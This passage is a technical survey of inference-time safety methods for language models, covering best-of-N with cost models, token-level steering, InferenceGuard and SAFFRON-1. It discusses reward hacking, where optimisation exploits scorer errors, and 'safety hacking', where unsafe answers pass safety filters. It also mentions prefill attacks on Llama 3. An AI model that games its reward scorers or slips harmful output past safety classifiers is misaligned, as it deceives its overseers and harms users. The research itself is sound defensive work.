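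A simple remedy is to add a prewritten refusal to every set of candidates. Rejecting the unsafe candidates then always leaves a response to return, and the set always contains the safe candidate that the guarantee from Pandit and colleagues requires. This works only if the cost model scores the refusal as safe, and in their tests the Safe RLHF cost model scored at least one plain refusal as unsafe.

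### The computation behind each answer

Training takes a lot of computation but happens once, while best-of-N adds computation to every answer. With N at 20 and responses of 300 tokens, the policy generates 6,000 tokens for each answer that a user sees, and the reward model and cost model each run 20 times. Generating the candidates in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. Rejection can save a little by running the cost model first and the reward model only on responses that pass.

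*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes that each additional candidate raises the expected best reward by less than the one before. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the highest reward among ten responses averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Ten more candidates raise this by only 0.33.

A developer can therefore save computation by stopping early. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) generates candidates in small batches and stops when the best one so far passes a threshold for acceptable quality. If none passes before the budget runs out, the system can refuse to answer. The same loop could use a cost limit. If half of a policy's responses to a prompt are within the limit, then sampling in batches of four, up to a maximum of 20, would take 4.3 responses on average. But the chosen response comes from a smaller set, so its reward will usually be lower than that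 of the best of 20.

LARA limits this kind of saving because it recommends setting N no lower than the number of responses per prompt in the calibration data, which was 20. A set of five has fewer low-cost responses to choose from, so a λ calibrated on sets of 20 may be too small to keep the average cost within the limit.

### Calibration prompts and real use

LARA's limit applies to the average cost over a particular mix of prompts. Suppose the selected responses have an average cost of +2 on dangerous prompts and −5 on ordinary ones. If 10% of the calibration prompts are dangerous, the overall average is −4.3, which meets a limit of −4. If 40% of the prompts in real use are dangerous, the average rises to −2.2 and exceeds the limit, even though λ and the model are the same.

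The researchers present the 97.5th percentile as a precaution against such a mismatch. It helps against an unlucky sample of calibration prompts, but resampling the same 2,000 prompts can't show how the model would respond to a kind of request that none of them contains. Their experiments don't test this case, since the calibration and test prompts both came from BeaverTails.

A developer could recalibrate by generating and scoring responses to recent prompts from real users, without any training. A fixed rejection limit needs no recalibration when the mix of prompts changes, because the decision to accept a response doesn't depend on what other users ask. But the change can still alter how often the system declines to answer, and the cost model may be less accurate on unfamiliar requests.

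## Steering a response while it is being written

Best-of-N scores a response only after the policy has finished it. If a 300-token response turns harmful after 50 tokens, the policy still writes the other 250 before the cost model can reject it. A system that scored the text as the policy wrote it could abandon a bad opening early and use the computation for a better one. But developers train reward models and cost models on finished responses, so it isn't obvious what their scores for unfinished ones mean.

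Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that a reward model can fit every comparison of finished responses and still give arbitrary scores to unfinished ones, because the Bradley–Terry loss is computed only on finished responses. Their example is a model that gives every unfinished response a score of zero and every finished response its proper score. Such a model could not help choose the next token, because all the candidates would tie until the last one.

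Real networks are unlikely to be so extreme. They probably score a fragment much as they would a short response with the same words, but that can mislead too. After a dangerous request, "There are several ways to" looks like the start of a harmful answer, but the next words could be "get help".

### Reweighting the next token

Methods that steer a model token by token mostly use one formula. Let x be the prompt, y the text so far and v a candidate for the next token:

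π(v | x, y) = π_ref(v | x, y) · exp(w · S(x, y, v)) / Z

S is the score of the text after v is added, w sets how strongly the score counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. S can be the reward, or the reward minus λ times the cost. If w is zero, the reference model's probabilities are unchanged.

Suppose a user has made a dangerous request, w is 1, and the reference model has three likely opening words:

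| Opening word | Reference probability | S | Probability × exp(S) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 60% | −1 | 0.22 | 8.7% |
| "Sorry" | 30% | +2 | 2.22 | 87.4% |
| "Well" | 10% | 0 | 0.10 | 3.9% |

The system draws a word from the new probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

The simplest choice of S is an ordinary reward model, despite the problem with fragments. *ARGS* (Alignment as Reward-Guided Search; Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) takes this approach. At each step, it takes the k most likely next tokens, scores the text with each one added, and either picks the token with the best combined score or samples one.

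On LLaMA-7B with ten candidates per token, ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. The same reward model both steered the text and measured this gain, so GPT-4's ratings are more independent evidence. GPT-4 rated the ARGS response as better or equally good in 64.33% of comparisons, which suggests that the fragment scores carried some useful information. But when Khanov and colleagues raised w beyond a certain point, even the average reward fell, and the text fitted the prompt less well. They suspect that a high w favours tokens that score well immediately over tokens that lead to a good response.

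ARGS is still a common point of comparison. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses it as the token-level baseline, with 25 candidates per token.

### Fragments that inherit the final label

Rashid and colleagues keep the formula but train the scorer on fragments. Their method, PARGS, cuts both responses in a comparison after i tokens and treats the opening of the preferred response as the preferred opening:

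L_i = −E[log σ(r(x, first i tokens of y_w) − r(x, first i tokens of y_l))]

Many of these individual labels are wrong, since a response can begin well and end badly. But a model trained on many examples learns to predict how likely an opening is to lead to the better response. If responses with one opening beat responses with another 80% of the time, the loss is smallest when the first opening scores 1.39 points higher, because σ(1.39) is about 80%. The researchers prove that this holds in general, given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network.

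The forecast is based on the responses in the preference dataset, which other models may have written, so it doesn't account for how the current policy would continue. If a careful policy and a careless one write the same opening words, PARGS gives both the same score.

### A forecast of the final score

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, make the forecast depend on the model that will finish the response. They train a value critic to estimate

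V(x, y) = the average score of finished responses when the reference model continues from y

One way to train the critic is to sample many responses from the reference model, score each one at the end, and fit the critic to predict that final score from every earlier point in the response. Each final score is a noisy target, but predicting the average final score from each point minimizes the expected squared error, and that average is the value the critic should output.

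They also propose a training method that can use existing text. The value of a fragment equals the average value after one more token, weighted by the reference model's probabilities. Training therefore adjusts each of the critic's estimates to agree with its estimates one token later, and the last estimate to match the actual score.

Because V is an average, the value of reward minus λ times cost is the reward value minus λ times the cost value. A developer could therefore train a reward critic and a cost critic, then change λ without retraining either. Mudgal and colleagues report that combining critics for several rewards works.

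They also report that a critic trained for one language model helped another without further training. Rashid and colleagues, by contrast, consider the need for a new critic for each new model a drawback of the method. The critic's forecast is exact only for the model it was trained on, but it may still be a good approximation for a similar one.

The formula with V as the score is the best policy for a problem that weighs expected gain against KL divergence one token at a time. It isn't the tilted distribution from the previous section, which solves the problem for whole responses. To sample from that distribution, w must be 1/β and the score of a fragment must be

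S = β · log E[exp(s/β)]

where s is the final combined score and E is the average over the reference model's continuations.

The plain average and the exact score can differ greatly. In the earlier example, a fragment leads to a refusal 70% of the time, at a cost of −3, and to a harmful answer 30% of the time, at a cost of +4. If s is minus the cost and β is 1, the plain average is 0.9 and the exact score is 2.64. The exact score is higher because later steering will avoid most of the harmful continuations, while the plain average is calculated as if steering stopped here. Nobody can compute the exact score directly, since the number of possible continuations grows exponentially with length. PARGS doesn't reach the whole-response distribution either. Rashid and colleagues show that its next-token probabilities come from the ratio of two RLHF policies for texts of different lengths.

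### Choosing whole blocks

Mudgal and colleagues also use their critic to choose several words at a time. The reference model writes K candidate blocks of M tokens each, the critic scores them, and the system keeps the best one and continues from there. Users can start reading after the first block, whereas best-of-N must finish every candidate before showing anything.

The researchers reached the same reward as best-of-N with up to ten times fewer candidates. That doesn't mean the text stayed ten times closer to the reference model. Their upper bound on the KL divergence applies the best-of-N formula to every block:

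KL ≤ (log K − (K − 1)/K) · (number of blocks)

A 300-token response has ten blocks of up to 32 tokens. Choosing among six candidates for each block gives an upper bound of 9.6 on the divergence from the original model, compared with about 3.1 for choosing among 60 finished responses. The true divergence may be much lower. The researchers limit their comparison to values below 10 because policies further from the original model show clear signs of overfitting to the scorer.

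Rashid and colleagues compared the approaches on Reddit summaries written by GPT2-large and on UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions, with Zephyr-7B as the language model. The table gives average rewards from a separate full-response reward model:

| Method | Reddit summaries | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling without steering | −0.11 | −0.18 |
| Controlled Decoding | 0.32 | −0.04 |
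| ARGS | 1.57 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 1.15 |

PARGS scored higher than ARGS in both columns, which supports training on fragments, although the UltraFeedback difference is not much larger than the standard errors of about 0.1. PARGS also matched best-of-10 on summaries, but best-of-10 scored far higher on UltraFeedback and on a dialogue dataset with Llama-2-7B, where best-of-10 averaged 0.17 and PARGS averaged −0.88. The low scores for Controlled Decoding come from a rival team's tests, which used it to steer single tokens rather than blocks.

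These experiments measured preference, not harm, which token-level steering did reduce in the LARA experiments.

### A budget for each response

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, want every response to stay within a cost limit, not just the average one. Their method, InferenceGuard, gives each response a budget d and deducts costs from it as the text grows. If z_t is the budget left before step t and C_t is the cost of that step, then

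z_0 = d

z_{t+1} = (z_t − C_t) / γ

The discount factor γ is 0.999 in the experiments, so later costs count for slightly less. The variable z summarises all the information about past costs that the search needs. Without it, a system choosing the next block could not determine whether a cost of 5 would stay within the allowed total.

The experiments use a budget of 10. Suppose three successive blocks cost 3, 4 and 5, and ignore the discount:

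| Block | Cost | Budget left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | −2 |

Applying γ once per block would change the last figure only to −1.99.

While the remaining budget z is above zero, the search ranks responses by reward alone. Once z reaches zero or less, a large fixed penalty n replaces the reward. The third block above would incur this penalty, so the search would rank any continuation with a cost below 3 above it. Continuations with costs of 0 and 2 both keep their full reward, so the difference in cost doesn't affect their ranking. The budget therefore works like the rejection limit for finished responses, but the search can apply it before the response is complete.

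A search with a budget needs a forecast of whether the budget will last. Each of the first two blocks fit within the budget, but together they left only 3 points. If every sensible continuation uses more than that, the response can no longer be completed sensibly within the budget, even though z is still positive.

### The critic and the search

InferenceGuard gets this forecast from a value critic with about 0.7 billion parameters. The critic doesn't read the text. It takes the hidden states and stored attention data that the language model has already computed, together with z. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues trained it on five sampled responses to each training prompt from PKU-SafeRLHF. The critic has two outputs, or heads:

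- The safety head estimates the probability that some budget will remain at the end.
- The reward head predicts the discounted reward of the finished response.

Separate heads let the developer change the penalty n without retraining the critic. An unfinished response gets the predicted reward if the safety head gives a probability above 50%, and the penalty otherwise. For a finished response, the system uses the actual reward and remaining budget instead of a forecast. If the cost model can score fragments, the system can also check the actual budget after each block.

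The search keeps several unfinished responses, called beams, in play at once. In the main experiments it works as follows:

1. The language model writes 128 continuations of 32 tokens each.
2. The system scores every continuation and looks for any that avoid the penalty.
3. If it finds none, it samples again, and this time bars each token from the positions where it appeared in the failed attempts.
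4. It keeps the best 32 continuations and extends them, until the responses reach 128 tokens.

Each block gets at most two rounds of sampling. If the second round also fails, the search continues with the best candidates it has. Even without retries, the language model generates 16,384 tokens to produce a response of at most 128 tokens.

### Results on Alpaca and Beaver

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues tested InferenceGuard on Alpaca-7B and Beaver-7B-v3, the starting and final models of Safe RLHF. They modified the competing methods to account for cost, using either a fixed λ of 5 or the budget penalty. One of these methods, RE-Control, adjusts a model's hidden states during generation using a value network. The safety rate is the share of responses whose total cost stayed within 10, as scored by the same cost model that steered the search.

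| Method | Alpaca safety rate | Alpaca reward | Beaver safety rate | Beaver reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 29.47% | 6.15 | 75.89% | 5.83 |
| RE-Control with λ | 29.70% | 6.19 | 75.90% | 5.91 |
| ARGS with λ | 75.80% | 3.21 | 81.00% | 2.26 |
| ARGS, cost only | 81.60% | 0.19 | 98.40% | 0.01 |
| Best-of-200 with λ | 54.20% | 5.25 | 85.80% | 6.61 |
| Best-of-200 with budget | 60.07% | 7.51 | 97.76% | 9.01 |
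| Beam search with λ | 50.19% | 6.58 | 87.35% | 8.63 |
| Beam search with budget | 58.89% | 8.29 | 97.36% | 10.31 |
| InferenceGuard without critic | 88.14% | 7.08 | 99.70% | 10.26 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.04% | 6.81 | 100% | 10.27 |

Replacing λ with the budget improved both safety and reward for best-of-N and beam search. The λ versions kept trading reward for lower costs in responses that were already safe. The researchers did not calibrate λ as LARA does, so a better weight might have narrowed the gap, but raising λ from 5 to 10 made little difference. With 500 Alpaca candidates, the safety rate rose from 52.17% to 54.01% and the reward fell.

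On Alpaca, beam search with the same penalty and number of beams as InferenceGuard reached 58.89%. Without its critic, InferenceGuard scored about 29 points higher, and the critic added another 2.9 points, so the budget alone doesn't explain InferenceGuard's lead. The researchers describe ordinary beam search as blind to its previous mistakes, which suggests that most of the gain comes from retrying with the failed tokens barred.

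ARGS gained safety but produced very poor text. Most of its responses were short, and many of the published examples are broken sentences. InferenceGuard can also produce awkward text, because barring likely tokens sometimes forces the model into odd wording. One refusal from the version with the critic includes the warning that "this type conversation might have dangerous implications towards reality". The reward also fell slightly when the researchers added the critic.

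The search is also slow. Alpaca took 71 seconds to produce a response with InferenceGuard and the critic, compared with 1.1 seconds without steering. The times for Beaver were 39 and 1.2 seconds.

### "Almost surely safe" and 91%

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of InferenceGuard with an infinite penalty for exhausting the budget, an optimal policy stays within budget almost surely, meaning with probability one. The proof assumes that such a policy exists and that its expected penalty is finite. Any chance of going over budget, however small, would make the expected penalty infinite, which contradicts the second assumption.

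The theorem describes the best policy if a safe one exists, but it doesn't show that a search will find that policy. Unlike free sampling, a search can meet the condition because it can discard responses entirely. The theory assumes that the hidden states hold all the information needed to determine later costs and rewards.

The search in the experiments departs from this ideal because the penalty is finite, the critic makes mistakes, and the language model writes only 128 candidates at a time. The system also continues when both rounds of sampling fail, so it may return a response that is over budget. On Alpaca, 8.96% of responses were over budget, or about 305 if the test used all 3,400 test prompts in the dataset.

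Safe responses to many of these prompts seem to be very rare in Alpaca's output. When the budget penalty was used to select the best of 500 finished responses, the selected response was within budget only 65.74% of the time, so for about a third of the prompts, none of the 500 candidates seems to have been within budget.

Beaver is an easier case because it was within budget three times in four without any steering. Its 100% is a measured result and does not confirm the theorem. With no failures in 3,400 independent tests, the true failure rate on similar prompts could still be as high as about 0.09%, at 95% confidence. Like the guarantees for average cost, the theorem and the measurement apply only to the cost model's scores.

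### Costs below zero

The theory also assumes that costs are never negative, which Ji, Ramesh and colleagues consider natural because unsafe text incurs a penalty. But the experiments use the cost model from Safe RLHF, which gives safe responses negative costs, and average costs in the results go as low as −4.21. The paper and its appendices don't mention clipping negative costs to zero or shifting the scale, so the experiments don't appear to meet the assumption.

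The safety part of the theorem still holds. The infinite penalty applies whenever the budget runs out, including at the end, so a policy with a finite expected penalty finishes every response within the limit. But the claim that this policy is also the most rewarding one allowed fails. If a fourth block with a cost of −4 followed the three blocks in the earlier example, the total cost would be 8, which is within the limit of 10, but the idealised method would rule the response out because the budget was below zero after the third block.

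Negative costs also make the limit less meaningful, because safe passages can offset harmful ones within a single response, much as safe responses offset harmful ones in an average. For example, if the budget starts at 10 and the first two blocks have costs of −8 and 15, the budget rises to 18 and then falls to 3. The response passes even though the second block's cost exceeds the entire starting budget.

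Clipping negative costs to zero would prevent this. The budget would stay at 10 after the first block and fall to −5 after the second. Adding a constant to every cost would also remove the negative values, but then every token would use up some of the budget, and a long harmless answer could fail because of its length.

Adding up the scores of fragments causes a related problem. If the cost model scores the whole text so far at each step, a harmful first sentence is counted again at every later step. The system could instead count only the change in cost since the previous fragment, so that the total equals the cost of the finished response. But the change is negative whenever the text becomes safer, as when it turns into a refusal, and this again violates the assumption that costs are never negative. A cost model trained to score the harm added by each new passage would fit the theory better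 than one trained on whole responses.

### The computation spent on scoring

Steering token by token needs far more calls to the scorer than best-of-N does. For a 300-token response, ARGS with ten candidates per token makes 3,000 calls, while best-of-20 makes 20. But the number of tokens processed per call can differ. Best-of-20 processes 6,000 tokens in total. ARGS processes 3,000 if the scorer stores its earlier calculations, because each call then adds just one new token, and about 450,000 if the scorer has to process the whole text again each time.

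The added computation also depends on the scorer's size relative to the language model. Rashid and colleagues estimate that scoring ten candidates per token adds 47% to the computation when the language model is Llama-2-7B and the reward model is about a twentieth of its size. With the much smaller GPT2-large as the language model, the same reward model adds 430%. They estimate that best-of-10 adds 900% because it generates nine more responses, not counting the scoring. By these estimates, token-level steering takes less computation than best-of-N if the scorer is small and stores its calculations, though the steered responses often had lower rewards.

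*SAFFRON-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favourable result for searches that follow several continuations at once, which gave less protection than best-of-N, the simplest method, for the same computation. The researchers attacked Llama 3 8B by forcing the start of its response, and used Llama Guard 3 1B, a safety classifier, to score the candidates. At about 90 trillion floating-point operations, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time against best-of-N, 70% against beam search and 80% against Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead along many possible continuations.

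The researchers blame the number of scorer calls. To compare ten possible next tokens, a tree search must call the scorer ten times, and it does this again at every step on every branch. Exploring more widely made beam search safer but much more expensive:

| Branches per step in beam search | Computation | Attack success rate | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 122 TFLOP | 78.1% | 1.80 |
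| 4 | 320 TFLOP | 56.2% | 0.80 |

The efficiency score is log(L/computation) divided by the attack success rate, where L is a computation limit that the researchers set at 500 TFLOP for beam search. They take the lower score in the second row as evidence that wider exploration is less efficient, but the result depends on L. At a limit of 5,000 TFLOP, the scores would be 4.75 and 4.89, and wider exploration would look slightly better. All the reported success rates are also multiples of 1/32, which suggests that the test used only 32 prompts. The drop in attack success from 90.6% to 87.5% when Monte Carlo tree search looked two steps ahead would then reflect a single prompt. The comparison of the three methods at equal computation is better evidence because it doesn't depend on L.

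### Scoring every next token at once

Qiu and colleagues reduce the number of calls by changing what the scorer returns. An ordinary scorer takes the text with one candidate token added and returns one number. Their scorer takes the text so far and returns a number for every token in the vocabulary, estimating the score the text would get with that token added. One call therefore replaces a separate call for each candidate. The search is a form of beam search that considers only likely next tokens and keeps the highest-scoring continuations.

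Training such a scorer looks expensive, because each position in a text would need a label for every possible next token. The researchers instead use only the token that actually came next. If M is the new scorer and R is the original one, the loss at each position is

(M(text so far)[next token] − R(text so far + next token))²

Llama Guard 3 1B labeled the HH-RLHF dialogue dataset, producing about 4 million token-level scores. The researchers then fine-tuned the same classifier to produce the full list of token scores. Because the classifier could already judge safety, it mainly had to learn to anticipate the next token. Tokens that never followed similar text in the training data have no direct labels, so the classifier's estimates for them may be poor. The search therefore avoids continuations outside the training data.

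SAFFRON-1 also saves computation by storing results in a tree. If two candidates begin with the same 20 tokens, the system reuses the stored results for those tokens and computes only the rest. Qiu and colleagues report that SAFFRON-1 resisted attacks considerably better than best-of-N with the same amount of computation, even when best-of-N used the same storage method.

InferenceGuard reduces scorer calls differently, by scoring blocks of 32 tokens. A 128-token response needs only four rounds of scoring if there are no retries, and the critic reuses hidden states that the language model has already computed. These savings may explain why block-wise search did well in those experiments while Qiu and colleagues found ordinary tree search inefficient, although the two teams also used different models and prompts, and only one tested attacks. Making fewer calls doesn't make the scores more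 accurate. SAFFRON-1's scorer learns to imitate Llama Guard's verdicts on unfinished text, so its training data includes any mistakes in those verdicts.

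## How optimisation exploits the scorers' errors

Any method that picks high-scoring responses also favours the scorer's errors, because most winners score highly partly for their quality and partly because the scorer overrates them. Suppose a reward model's score equals true quality plus an independent error, and each follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A random response has an average error of 0, but the highest-scoring of 20 responses has an average score of 2.64, of which 1.32 points are quality and 1.32 points are error. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

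Selection still helps in this example, because the winner's true quality is above average and keeps rising with N. The error makes this improvement smaller than the gain in score. If the error's standard deviation were twice that of quality, a fifth of the gain in score would reflect better true quality.

True quality falls only if the scorer's errors are worse among high-scoring responses than among ordinary ones. Suppose longer answers were usually better in the training data, so the reward model learned to favour length. Moderate selection for high scores would find fuller answers, but strong selection would find answers far longer than any in the training data, and the extra length would add nothing. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

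### Overoptimisation curves

Plotting the rise and fall of true quality requires reliable judgements of a very large number of responses, which are too expensive to get from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and defined its score as the true quality. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of responses. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO, and tracked the gold score.

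In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score continued to rise. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fit the gold score:

Best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The starting model's score is zero. The coefficients α and β are fitted separately for each method. α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reverse it. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25, it would peak at d = 2 (a KL divergence of 4, or about 147 samples) and return to zero at d = 4 (a KL divergence of 16, or about 24 million samples).

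Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and found that it still fitted at up to 60,000 samples. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so developers could optimise against them for longer. Training a proxy on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 it was barely better than chance, whatever its size. Policy size made little difference. Policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence.

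Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-N did for the same gain, so a KL divergence of 10 doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation in both methods. At equal proxy scores, the two methods' curves looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak.

The experiment can't show what happens when human labels are mistaken, because it treats the gold model as correct by definition. If the gold model gave a high score to a robotic hand that only appeared to grasp an object, the experiment would count that as a success.

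### Later corrections to the curves

Later experiments with open models found the same rise and fall. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and flipped a quarter of its labels to simulate disagreement among human annotators.

Gao and colleagues took the usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N as exact, but *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) treats it as an upper bound, so some best-of-N points may belong slightly further left on the horizontal axis.

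A larger gap concerned training data, because Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which each response has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ. The best of N such responses is about σ√(2 log N) above average, and the KL divergence K of best-of-N is roughly log N, so the gain grows as the square root of K. The comparisons impose a separate limit. M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, and nobody can knowingly choose a response better than the best of those. Together, the two limits give

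gain ≤ σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

By this formula, extra data soon adds little, since going from 10,000 to 1 million relevant comparisons raises the limit on the gain by only about 21%. The formula assumes that a comparison gives no information about responses other than those compared, which is false whenever a real reward model generalises. Even so, it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. It describes the largest possible gain, which levels off as K increases, so it complements the fitted curves and does not replace their prediction of a fall.

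### The hacking threshold

If true quality rises and then falls during optimisation, a developer should stop at the peak, which Khalaf and colleagues call the hacking threshold. They try to prove that best-of-N has at most one such threshold. To do this, they convert each response's score to a percentile, the share of the reference model's responses that score lower. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so the conversion doesn't change which response it picks.

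Their theorem describes how average true quality changes as N, or a similar setting, increases. It assumes that true quality is bounded and never negative, and that each increase in the setting shifts probability steadily from low-scoring responses to high-scoring ones, as happens in best-of-N. Under these conditions, average true quality changes direction at most once, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper calls reward hacking inevitable, but the theorem allows a proxy that never causes it.

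As written, the theorem is too general. Suppose true quality depends on the proxy's ranking as follows:

| Position in the proxy's ranking | True quality |
|---|---|
| Bottom 50% | 0 |
| Next 49% | 1 |
| Next 0.99% | 0 |
| Top 0.01% | 1 |

This satisfies all the conditions, but average quality under best-of-N rises from 0.49 at N = 1 to 0.92 at N = 7, falls to 0.06 at N = 500, and rises again to 0.99 at N = 50,000. The conclusion does hold for best-of-N if true quality rises to a single peak and then falls as the proxy score increases, which may describe many reward models reasonably well.

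The proposed remedy, HedgeTune, needs a set of responses that have both a proxy score and a true score, perhaps from a stronger model that is too expensive for everyday use. It looks for the setting at which a small increase would not change average true quality. In ordinary best-of-N this setting is N, and in the version that chooses by weighted lottery it is how strongly the lottery favours high scores. A third option, Best-of-Poisson, draws the number of samples at random around a chosen average, which closely approximates the tilted distribution with a single setting. If true quality has several peaks, HedgeTune could stop at the wrong one.

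To test the idea, the researchers generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and altered the scores so that the proxy was right except among its highest-scoring responses, where a higher score meant lower quality. When this error affected the top 5% of responses, a tuned lottery gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N, starting at around 50 samples. They also trained small proxies on a gold model's labels and scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. When overoptimisation occurred, tuning recovered the peak gold reward. If the proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, the best setting ignored the proxy and returned an ordinary response.

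### How false acceptances win

When a cost model is added to best-of-N, it filters out responses it scores as unsafe and the reward model ranks the rest, so errors in either model can affect which response is chosen. Wachi and colleagues call it safety hacking when the chosen response passes the safety check but is unsafe.

The probability of this depends on how the reward model ranks the false acceptances. In the extreme case, 5% of the policy's samples are false acceptances and every one of them has a higher reward than every safe response. One false acceptance among the candidates is then enough, so the chance of returning one is 1 − 0.95^N. The table compares this with two other rankings, assuming that the other 95% of samples are safe and pass the check:

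| How the reward model ranks false acceptances | N = 1 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above every safe response | 5% | 56% | 96% |
| No differently from safe responses | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Below every safe response | 5% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

The assumption about the ranking is what makes the first row extreme. The cost model is equally accurate in all three rows.

Wachi and colleagues use the same extreme ranking to show that high average accuracy gives little protection. If one sample in 1,000 is a false acceptance, both scorers can have very small average errors, yet the top-ranked of about 3,000 samples is a false acceptance 95% of the time.

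Their main theorem covers less extreme rankings. Choose any reward level t. Let a be the chance that a sample is safe, accepted and scores above t, and let b be the chance that it is a false acceptance and scores above t. A false acceptance is certain to win if at least one scores above t and no accepted safe response does, which gives a lower bound:

P(safety hacking) ≥ (1 − a)^N − (1 − a − b)^N

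Similarly, a safe response is certain to win if at least one scores above t and no false acceptance does, which gives an upper bound:

P(safety hacking) ≤ 1 − (1 − b)^N + (1 − a − b)^N

For example, if b is 1%, a is 0.1% and N is 200, the probability is between 71% and 98%. This range depends only on the responses above t, so it holds even if most false acceptances have low rewards and the average safe response scores higher than the average unsafe one.

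A second theorem gives a condition under which the chance of safety hacking approaches 100% as N grows without limit. It must be possible to keep raising t so that the expected number of accepted safe responses above it approaches zero while the expected number of false acceptances above it keeps increasing. This happens, for instance, if true rewards stay within a fixed range and the reward model's errors are normally distributed but more widely spread for false acceptances than for safe responses. False acceptances then eventually get the highest scores, however rare they are.

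The theorems assume independent samples, so they don't cover InferenceGuard or other searches that build a response step by step. Wachi and colleagues suggest that such searches could favour false acceptances more strongly, because each step steers towards high scores, but they did not test this.

### Safety hacking in a simulation and in language models

In a simulation, a filter correctly accepted 39% of candidates as safe, wrongly accepted 1% that were unsafe, and correctly rejected the other 60%. The accepted safe candidates had a true reward of 0.8, and the reward model's errors on them had a standard deviation of 0.2. The unsafe candidates that the filter accepted had a true reward of 0.2, and the errors on them had a standard deviation of 1.0.

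Increasing the number of candidates from one to 8,192 raised the unsafe share of returned answers from 2.3% to 99.96% and lowered the average true reward from about 0.79 to 0.20. Choosing at random among the accepted candidates kept the unsafe share near 2.3%. With the error for false acceptances reduced to 0.2, the same as for safe candidates, best-of-N returned no unsafe answers by N = 32. A larger N did harm only when the reward model's errors were larger for false acceptances than for safe candidates.

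The language-model experiment used the 714 harmful requests and the Qwen2.5-7B responses described earlier. Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, filtered the responses, and the first-round reward model from Safe RLHF ranked the ones that passed. A separate classifier from HarmBench then labelled each chosen response as safe or unsafe.

As N rose from 1 to 256, the share of unsafe answers rose from 9.1% to 13.4%. At N = 256, 1.6 of the 13.4 percentage points came from cases where the filter accepted no safe answer, and nearly all the rest came from cases where an unsafe answer outranked every safe one. GPT-5-mini's ratings of the answers' safety and usefulness fell as N grew, although the reward model's scores kept rising.

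The researchers then replaced the reward model with Skywork-Reward-V2, a general-purpose model, and kept the candidates, the filter's decisions and the safety labels the same. This time, the share of unsafe answers fell from 9.1% at N = 1 to 6.8% at N = 256.

The difference may come from the preferences used to train the two reward models. The annotators for Safe RLHF ignored harm when they ranked responses for helpfulness, so its reward model is unlikely to score a refusal above a detailed harmful answer. A general-purpose reward model probably learned from preferences that took some account of safety. If so, scoring reward and cost separately has a drawback in best-of-N, because the reward score does not penalise a harmful response that the cost model misses.

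The rise from 9.1% to 13.4% is far smaller than it would be in the extreme case. The reward model didn't always prefer the unsafe responses, and the average includes prompts with no false acceptances, where N doesn't affect safety. With the ShieldGemma filter, the share rose from 12.1% to 14.8%. When that filter accepted both safe and unsafe responses, the reward model ranked an unsafe one first 35% of the time. The HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes, so some responses counted as false acceptances may have been safe.

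### Limiting concentration on false acceptances

Best-of-N puts all its weight on one response. Wachi and colleagues propose spreading the weight over the accepted responses so that no small group dominates. To measure concentration, they divide the probability that the method returns a given response by the probability that a random choice from the accepted set would return it. Their coefficient C is the average of this ratio over the responses the method returns. It is 1 for a random choice and increases as the method becomes more selective.

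If a share κ of the accepted responses is unsafe, the chance of returning an unsafe one is at most

κ + √((C − 1) · κ · (1 − κ))

With κ at 5% and C at 2, the limit is about 27% for any N. In the extreme case, ordinary best-of-N would exceed this limit once N reaches 7.

Their method, constrained pessimistic sampling, first clips very high and very low rewards to a fixed range. It then gives each accepted response a weight of

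max((reward − c)/β, 0)

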